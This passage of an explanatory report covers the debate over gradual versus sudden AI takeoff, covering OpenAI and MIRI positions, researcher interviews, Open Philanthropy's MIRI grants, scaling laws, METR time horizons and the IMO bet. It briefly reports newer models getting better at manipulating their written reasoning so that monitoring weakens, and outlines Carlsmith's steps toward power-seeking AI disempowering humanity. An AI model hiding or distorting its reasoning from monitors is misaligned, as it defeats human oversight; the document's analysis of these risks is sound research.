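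In 2021 Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he turned to theory. The centre's best-known problem was how to make an AI report what it knows when people can't check its answers. Christiano wanted methods for which nobody could think of a plausible failure. He chose this approach partly because inventing a failure on paper is often quicker than running an experiment, and partly because such methods might work however quickly AI advanced, so that his research wouldn't depend on his forecast. The centre also started a team, which later became METR, to test existing models for dangerous abilities.

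Researchers on the other side of the takeoff debate valued his work. In 2018 Soares called him a top-tier researcher who was working directly on the core problems of alignment, and wanted more people to work on them directly.

### What AI companies infer from continuity

OpenAI explicitly connects its practice to its view of takeoff. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to imagine AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated weak systems with great caution, as practice for that moment, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that releasing models helps safety because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

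OpenAI also observes that people in the field judged the release of ChatGPT differently depending on whether they expected progress to be continuous. It is hard to tell from OpenAI's own account whether its belief came before its change in policy. OpenAI wrote the account after ChatGPT's release, and it earns money from releasing models, so it benefits from a theory in which releases are good for safety. The theory may still be right, but we would need statements from before the policy changed to know whether the theory caused the change.

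MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* calls OpenAI's message about the pace of AGI development confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean. It also says that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

*An Alien Mind*, a more recent essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), shows that someone can expect extremely fast progress without favoring theoretical research. Pachocki strongly expects that the current pace could continue until AI improves itself, with further "capability jumps" in the next few years. He attributes long-term progress mainly to computing power, so these jumps may be large steps along a trend rather than breaks in it. He recommends monitoring models, using automated researchers to work on alignment, and slowing down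 when confidence in safety is too low. He thinks a satisfactory theory of how models behave in situations unlike their training is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, and this matters more to him than whether such a theory would be useful.

Pachocki also discusses OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. The company's evaluations indicate that this safety method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. A method that worked on one model can thus weaken on its successors even without a sudden jump in capabilities. But because the decline has been gradual, OpenAI noticed it while the method was still useful, as the argument for gradual takeoff predicts.

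### How researchers explain their choices

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI, contains 17 interviews with safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews covered "hard takeoff", meaning that AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. This definition concerns how long the change takes, not whether it is continuous. Four participants thought hard takeoff was likely and one thought it was unlikely. The other twelve may have had opinions that didn't come up.

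Three participants stressed the same critical threshold, the point at which AI can do AI research, but they recommended different work. Hubinger thought it essential to understand the inside of neural networks, because he believed nothing else could reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra wanted more testing of models' outward behaviour, which she thought might provide up to 85 percent of what is needed. She thought breakthroughs in understanding their insides might take too long. David Krueger was interested in technical work that would show policymakers why they need to regulate AI. He found it highly plausible that the transition would take less than a month, while Cotra expected several months to a couple of years, but neither proposed the theoretical research that suits a sudden takeoff according to the simple argument.

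Several participants instead chose work because they could do it now. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models. Two of them thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, since nobody can experiment on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. They compared this to watching out for an approaching truck even though heart disease kills more people. Their argument is about where research can make a difference, and it would apply under either view of takeoff. Richard Ngo mostly avoided justifying research by a particular scenario, because he thought understanding helps in ways people can't predict.

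Nine participants thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments about risk, and four complained that its research had been too theoretical. Hubinger, who had left MIRI by then, defended its earlier approach, saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did much of its theoretical work. He thought the best work was now all empirical. People could accept his explanation without changing their minds about takeoff, because better models made experiments more informative for everyone. No current MIRI staff took part (FAR AI approached some, but none were available), so the interviews can't show how MIRI would have answered the criticism.

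The interviews also give reason to doubt that institutions will use the time a gradual takeoff gives them. Noah Siegel expected people to compare AI with early aeroplanes, which crashed but seemed worth the damage, and so to ignore warnings from smaller accidents.

### The February 2026 summit

In the survey discussed earlier, 59 attendees at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security also rated where the community should direct more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for the risk that misaligned AI takes over was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this risk, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

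This link is between priorities and forecasts of timelines, not takeoff. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and didn't ask whether AI's abilities would jump before or after that point. One respondent felt that many arguments for slower timelines were really about takeoff, because they concerned how long AI would take to spread through the economy. Respondents with short timelines also tended to give high risk estimates, which could explain these priorities even if views on takeoff had no effect.

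Respondents agreed more about the danger that people would use AI to seize power. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for it, and the average was +0.78. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. But these answers concern additional effort, so someone might vote against technical research because they thought it already had enough people. A commenter also suspected that some respondents had voted for more of everything while others had imagined dividing a fixed budget.

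The same commenter objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster, associated with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter guessed that this cluster represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Prominent members of the cluster had written memos urging more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power, and the organisers had put some of those memos on the reading list. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got priority, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

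Another commenter named five clusters besides the one the organisers had drawn on: MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine learning, researchers who study how many AIs and human institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. If MIRI was not one of them, the survey largely missed the people best known for expecting a sudden takeoff.

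## Did funders pay for research that matched their own beliefs?

A researcher's view of takeoff can shape the field only if someone funds work based on it. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, could therefore have influenced alignment research through its own beliefs, whatever researchers thought. It published reasons for its grants to MIRI, and insiders answered Yudkowsky's December 2025 request for evidence about how it made decisions. The grant pages are about the quality and relevance of MIRI's research, and Yudkowsky's complaint was about timelines and risk estimates, so neither source is mainly about takeoff.

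### Four grants to MIRI

Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants for MIRI's general support, worth about $14.6 million in total.

| Award date | Amount | Main reasons given | Takeoff mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Strong doubts about the research, outweighed by MIRI's early work on alignment, its unusual approach and the chance that the doubts were mistaken | No |
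| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review of one result, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly | No |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with a committee setting the amount | No |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same as in 2019 | No |

Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists its share of the last grant as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

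MIRI came to depend on this support. The first grant equaled about a quarter of its annual budget of roughly $2 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of the budget, and MIRI later expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money to cover about 60 percent of its budget for the next two years (MIRI 2020).

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge and reviewed it at length before making the first grant. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results from its agent foundations research, four of which dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about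 100 hours trying to understand the research. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' impression by comparing the five pieces to the work an intelligent graduate student might do in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The possibility of short timelines therefore counted against MIRI's theoretical research in 2016, although Yudkowsky later argued that Open Philanthropy's long timelines had worked against MIRI.

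Views on takeoff don't explain the advisers' opinions well either. Christiano, who published the best-known case for gradual takeoff two years later, tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had considered the alignment problem the longest and could better see how MIRI's research might help. MIRI gave catastrophic accidents an unusually high probability, and Open Philanthropy also counted this pessimism in MIRI's favour, because it thought the field would benefit from some people who concentrated on how standard approaches could fail.

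The review is weaker evidence about MIRI's research than it may seem. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If a poor review was about equally likely in both cases, it should hardly change anyone's mind about the research. Open Philanthropy considered its own verdict uncertain, and gave MIRI some money partly for that reason.

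Reputation also affected the decision. Funding MIRI to grow as fast as possible would have cost Open Philanthropy about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It thought a case could be made for any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million, and chose $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal" its attitude. It was also concerned that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI safety, for fear of being associated with MIRI. A commenter in the 2025 discussion had heard a harsher version, in which academics called MIRI's staff cranks and Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. This is second-hand, but the published concern makes it more plausible. Open Philanthropy didn't connect MIRI's poor reputation with its view of takeoff.

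### Larger grants, shorter explanations

The following year, a highly regarded machine-learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy didn't name, wrote a very positive review of "logical induction", one of the five results from 2016. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the review was a major reason for raising MIRI's support to $1.25 million a year. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other safety research. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support for an agenda it still doubted, so it probably wasn't looking only for research that matched its own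 beliefs.

The 2020 grant was about 15 times as large as the first, but Open Philanthropy's published explanation was only a few sentences long. It reused the wording from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*: the pros and cons were similar to before, and the amount came from the "aggregated judgments" of a committee. The grant pages don't give the members' individual judgements. MIRI's staff reviewed all four pages before publication, which could have made Open Philanthropy less frank, although the first page is blunt.

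Open Philanthropy used almost the same wording to explain grants for very different kinds of research. In 2020 it recommended $1,593,333 for Ought, a prosaic alignment organisation. Ought studied factored cognition, which involves splitting questions into smaller ones, and Christiano's iterated amplification relies on this. The explanation, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, again refers to earlier pros and cons and the committee's judgements. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* has a similar explanation for a $450,000 grant. This standard wording doesn't explain why the committee gave one organisation more than another.

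The amounts are hard to interpret too. Comparing MIRI with Ought could suggest that Open Philanthropy favoured theory over prosaic alignment, while comparing MIRI with OpenAI could suggest the opposite. MIRI's 2020 grant was nearly five times Ought's, but the two organisations may not have been able to spend the same amount. OpenAI, which developed its systems with machine learning, received $30 million in one grant, about twice as much as MIRI's four grants combined. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates the OpenAI grant to 2016, while a commenter in the 2025 discussion gives 2017.

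Open Philanthropy also gave small sums to AI Impacts, whose researchers had studied takeoff directly. In 2018, the year AI Impacts published its case against expecting a jump, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $100,000 over two years. It gave another $50,000 in November 2020. MIRI handled both grants for AI Impacts. The stated purpose was work on "strategic questions", with no mention of takeoff.

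### The two reports in Yudkowsky's complaint

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's report on timelines and Carlsmith's on risk represented the organisation's view. He recalled that they also told him to expect roughly the same view to guide decisions about MIRI's funding, and to address its premises if MIRI wanted money. This is first-hand testimony about what the staff said, but he gave no names or dates.

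Cotra's report estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she defined as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20 or 30 percent a year. She considered six hypotheses about how much computation the training would take, most based on comparisons with biology. The lowest was based on the computation a human brain does in one lifetime, with a median of about 10^28 operations using 2020 algorithms. The highest, with a median of about 10^41, was based on the computation all animal brains have done over evolution.

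Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve these requirements every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, while developers became able to afford more computation. Transformative AI becomes possible when a developer can afford the required computation. The date depends heavily on which hypothesis is right. For example, if the gap between affordable and required computation shrinks tenfold every four years, transformative AI arrives 12 years later if training takes 10^34 operations instead of 10^31.

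In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander summarises Cotra's forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra called her report informal, but Alexander pointed out that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner, replaced her numbers with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that could produce either 2030 or 2050, since people might choose inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

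Carlsmith's 5 percent, his estimate of the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The six steps are: (1) people can build AI able to plan and act strategically; (2) they have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones people would still want to use; (4) some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways; (5) these systems end up disempowering nearly all of humanity; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe. If each step had a probability of 0.9, the product would be 53 percent, so the low result depends on the probabilities assigned as well as the number of steps.

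Both reports came too late to have influenced the grants in the table, since Cotra first shared hers in the second half of 2020 and Carlsmith published his the next year. Staff may have held similar views before then, but to test Yudkowsky's claim about the reports themselves, we would need to know what happened to MIRI's later funding requests.

### What the insiders replied

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI when Open Philanthropy was funding it. He agreed that it would be reasonable to attribute to Open Philanthropy, around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10 percent risk of ruin, if he had to attribute beliefs to it at all, though this left out a lot of detail. But he thought these beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research, because people almost always want to act on shorter timelines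 and higher risks, where they expect to have more influence. He didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund work that would persuade the public of those dangers, but he recalled that few such projects were ready for funding in 2020.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research went further, saying he thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was for scenarios with shorter timelines and a higher risk of misalignment than the two reports gave. He cited a 2016 essay in which Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, wrote that he gave AGI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and that without this belief he would have given AI a lower priority. Shlegeris also said that many staff had shorter timelines and higher risk estimates than the reports. He had found Carlsmith's low estimate "silly" at the time, and thought most people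 working on Open Philanthropy's AI grants had higher ones.

Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. In 2021 he had given transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. By the time of the discussion, he put it above 50 percent by about 2031. He accepted that people might reasonably call his earlier timelines bad, but denied that this made his decisions bad. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need to predict its exact price.

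He also argued that Open Philanthropy would often have made worse decisions if it had followed the people with the shortest timelines. Many of them had wanted it to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. This suggests that timelines affected how people wanted to divide the budget between fields, even if Shah is right that they had little effect on the choice of technical projects.

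An earlier answer from Cotra, in the EA Forum question-and-answer session *AMA*, is harder to reconcile with the idea that timelines hardly mattered. She agreed that the difference between a median of 2050 and one of 2032 was a big deal, and said it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities and that the organisation was trying to do projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines. Her answer is valuable because she gave it before anyone was defending Open Philanthropy against Yudkowsky's charge. It is still compatible with part of what Shah and Shlegeris said, because a funder can take a 10 percent chance of short timelines seriously and still spend more on preparing for them if the chance rises to 60 percent.

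Others questioned whether the reports represented the views of people around Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, had the impression that these people generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. He and Toby Ord also cited 2017 forecasts from Oxford with much shorter timelines. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, saw the two reports as honest attempts to make the reasoning public so that others could argue with it. He granted that the writers' jobs at a large funder complicated matters, but thought having the discussion was more important.

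Yudkowsky replied that he didn't doubt their honesty. He thought Open Philanthropy hadn't realised how hard it was to form beliefs that weren't influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". Shlegeris's argument didn't persuade him either. He expected that if funders told researchers that AI was probably many years away and wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would pay for some papers just in case, the resulting papers would do more harm than good. Shlegeris thought this was a poor description of how the relevant staff saw their work. If Yudkowsky is right, Open Philanthropy could have funded the right subjects and still received bad research, so the disagreement can't be settled by looking at which subjects it funded.

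### Did grantees tell the funder what it wanted to hear?

While he was at the centre in Berkeley, Shah recalled, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion on something. The person refused because they didn't want grantees to match their beliefs too closely to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating, and argued that he and his colleagues were opinionated enough to make up their own minds. His story is first-hand evidence that at least one member of staff worried about conformity and tried to prevent it. It doesn't show that the precaution worked, and Shah accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway.

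He thought some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but guessed this was mostly because people regarded its staff as good thinkers, and less because it controlled money. He saw the same deference towards Yudkowsky among LessWrong readers, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If reputation was the main cause, people who never wanted a grant should have deferred about as much as people who wanted one.

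Yudkowsky suspected that Open Philanthropy chose people whose views suited it, and that researchers conformed because they knew implicitly what was good for their funding. His example was forecasters who had told a funder that an AI had only a 1 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant couldn't find that figure. In the forecasting tournament that seemed to be its source, the superforecasters had put the chance at 5 percent or more.

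The same participant pointed out that the superforecasters' error did not fit Yudkowsky's theory. Cotra's 2020 report predicted that someone would spend $1 billion training a single model in 2025. Two years later, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, or if it had selected people who agreed with it, their forecasts should have been much higher. Steinhardt added that Open Philanthropy had paid for forecasts he organised, and that those forecasters had also underestimated progress, as had some very good forecasters he consulted separately as a check.

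Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have secretly wanted a certain kind of disagreement. It had run a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, and he said that all the prize money went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. Forecasters could have guessed that it would welcome the same from them. The other participant replied that it would be just as easy to invent a story in which a funder wants forecasters with more extreme views than its own, to make itself look moderate. If both agreement and disagreement count as signs of conformity, no forecast could count against the theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he should become somewhat more confident that the superforecasters had been honest and wrong.

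### Records that could settle the question

Grant pages describe only the applications that succeeded. To find out whether Open Philanthropy favoured people who agreed with it, we would also need the applications it rejected. Suppose it funded 40 percent of applicants who expected a gradual takeoff and 20 percent of those who expected a sudden one. The gap could be due to bias, or the second group's proposals could have been worse. Internal quality ratings would help to distinguish the two. If the gap disappeared among proposals with the same rating, bias in the final decision would be a poor explanation.

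The ratings could also be biased, since Kahan's participants judged a scientist's expertise partly by whether they liked his conclusion. In a fairer test, outside reviewers would rate the same proposals with any statements about takeoff, timelines and risk removed. The 2016 review was a small step in this direction because it included eight academics from outside Open Philanthropy, but they mainly helped to assess MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers judged the relevance of the work.

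Records of rejected applications would still leave out people who never applied. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't engaged much with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause. If others with similar views gave up too, the records would make the organisation look more even-handed than it was. Its list of successful grants can also be misleading. A participant who searched the list for Steinhardt's forecasting project found nothing, and Steinhardt guessed this was because Open Philanthropy had paid the forecasting company directly.

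Comparing researchers' dated statements about takeoff from before and after they applied for a grant could help to measure conformity, if the comparison included rejected applicants. If only successful applicants moved towards the funder's view, the grant or the contact that came with it would be a likely cause. The funder's ratings of proposals could also be compared with those of a funder with different beliefs, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If both rated the same proposals highly, their beliefs about AI probably had little effect on which research they supported.

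### Funding now that companies do alignment research

Philanthropy still pays for a lot of research outside the AI companies. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. That is almost three times what it gave MIRI for general support between 2016 and 2020.

One donor's preferences can still decide whether a subject gets money. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced on the EA Forum that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and would consider a wider range of projects in right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. Before then, even an excellent proposal in these fields could have had little chance of getting Good Ventures' money through Open Philanthropy.

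But foundations now have less control over alignment research, because AI companies employ many of the researchers. Shah moved from a university centre that Open Philanthropy funded to Google DeepMind, whose safety plan lists approximate continuity as a core assumption. DeepMind thus explicitly links its research to a belief about takeoff, which Open Philanthropy never did in its published reasons for funding MIRI.

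## What has scaling shown about sudden jumps in AI ability?

The most direct support for the continuity that Google DeepMind assumes comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers train it with more computing power. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve:

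loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, with the model and its data growing to match. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range. OpenAI later used a similar curve to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

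But people care about what an AI can do, and a smooth fall in loss doesn't show that useful abilities arrive smoothly.

### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

Forum users argued about whether AI abilities jump suddenly after the 2021 dialogues, and Scott Alexander quotes the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure calculated from loss. The writer Gwern replied that scores on such a measure don't explain why a model is useful at 0.80, largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. Yudkowsky compared the appeal to trends to a shell game, in which abilities jump and somebody then points to a smooth line underneath. He said we could forecast the jumps from the line only if we had watched AI develop on a few other planets. Christiano answered that he would happily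 predict gradual progress in jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and that anyone who rejected all of these should propose another measure.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size.

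Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns credit with probability p^10. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent to 35 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

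Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, and it explains a lot. An ability that a finer measure would have predicted isn't a discontinuity in the sense used here. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A program with one bad line may not run, and a cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps doesn't gain access. Forecasters also need to choose the finer measure before the jump. They can do that for arithmetic, but it is much harder for an ability that no AI has shown and nobody knows how to divide into parts.

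### Jumps in older technologies

Another way to estimate how likely a jump is is to count jumps in other fields. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from ship sizes to the brightness of lamps. Like the project's 2018 page, it measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point definitely departed from it.

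Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one such jump. But the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. The LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a guess of 4 technologies in 50, which its writer thought might still be too high.

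Only two of the trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were about AI, and neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest won in 2012 by AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom. The contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison, and Grace cautioned that two trends aren't very many.

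Grace's account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thought somebody watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted. An AI might likewise improve steadily at planning, coding and persuasion, but become able to do something dangerous only when the weakest of these skills is good enough. Whether that counts as a discontinuity depends on whether anyone was tracking the weakest skill.

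The study also gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve. Trends in particular product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

### How well one trend fits METR's time horizons

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which METR usually estimates by paying experts to try it. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each AI's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

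The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, steady doubling fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A strong feedback loop would be expected to produce something like a hyperbola, so these data showed no sign of such a loop.

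Progress no longer follows a single trend. METR revised its estimates in early 2026, and a forum post about the revision, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also describes a clear acceleration in several measures. It seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

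AI progress can speed up without a sudden jump. A year at the new rate leaves AI only about one year ahead of the old trend, and AI Impacts recorded only jumps of at least ten years. At the old rate, tenfold growth took about 23 months, so to be ten years ahead, one new model would have needed a horizon about 145,000 times longer than the last, going from five hours to more than 300 years of full-time work. Because AI was already improving so quickly, a ten-year threshold that suits ships and bridges would miss jumps that almost anyone would call enormous.

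The latest measurements are also too imprecise to show small jumps. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led on METR's tasks with a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months would have given about 6.4 hours, and doubling every four months about 7.7. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result fits either rate or a large jump. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

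In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

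It is also unclear what a doubling of the horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some rapid growth in the horizon may have required little improvement in the models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size like the degrees on a thermometer. Without such units, nobody can establish whether a new model is a large or small improvement.

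Results on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A steady exponential thus describes AI's progress between 2019 and early 2025 well on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, but it is doubtful that it describes progress on other tasks or in other periods.

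### A gold medal in mathematics

The best-known recorded forecast in the takeoff dispute was about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the question in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. Developers had to build the AI before the contest it attempted, the AI had to work within the contest's time limits, and it could win in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

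In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had reached the gold-medal standard by solving the first five of the six problems. One commenter thought at first that OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the terms, but the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later paid out for "yes", with Christiano's agreement. Both men had at times given the deadline as the end of 2025 instead of the July contest, which caused some confusion on the market's page, but a win in July met either deadline.

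Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule the outcome favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of their trust. If no AI had won, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano included this calculation in his post, then moved it to a footnote after a commenter called a twofold change far too strong. Christiano agreed that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

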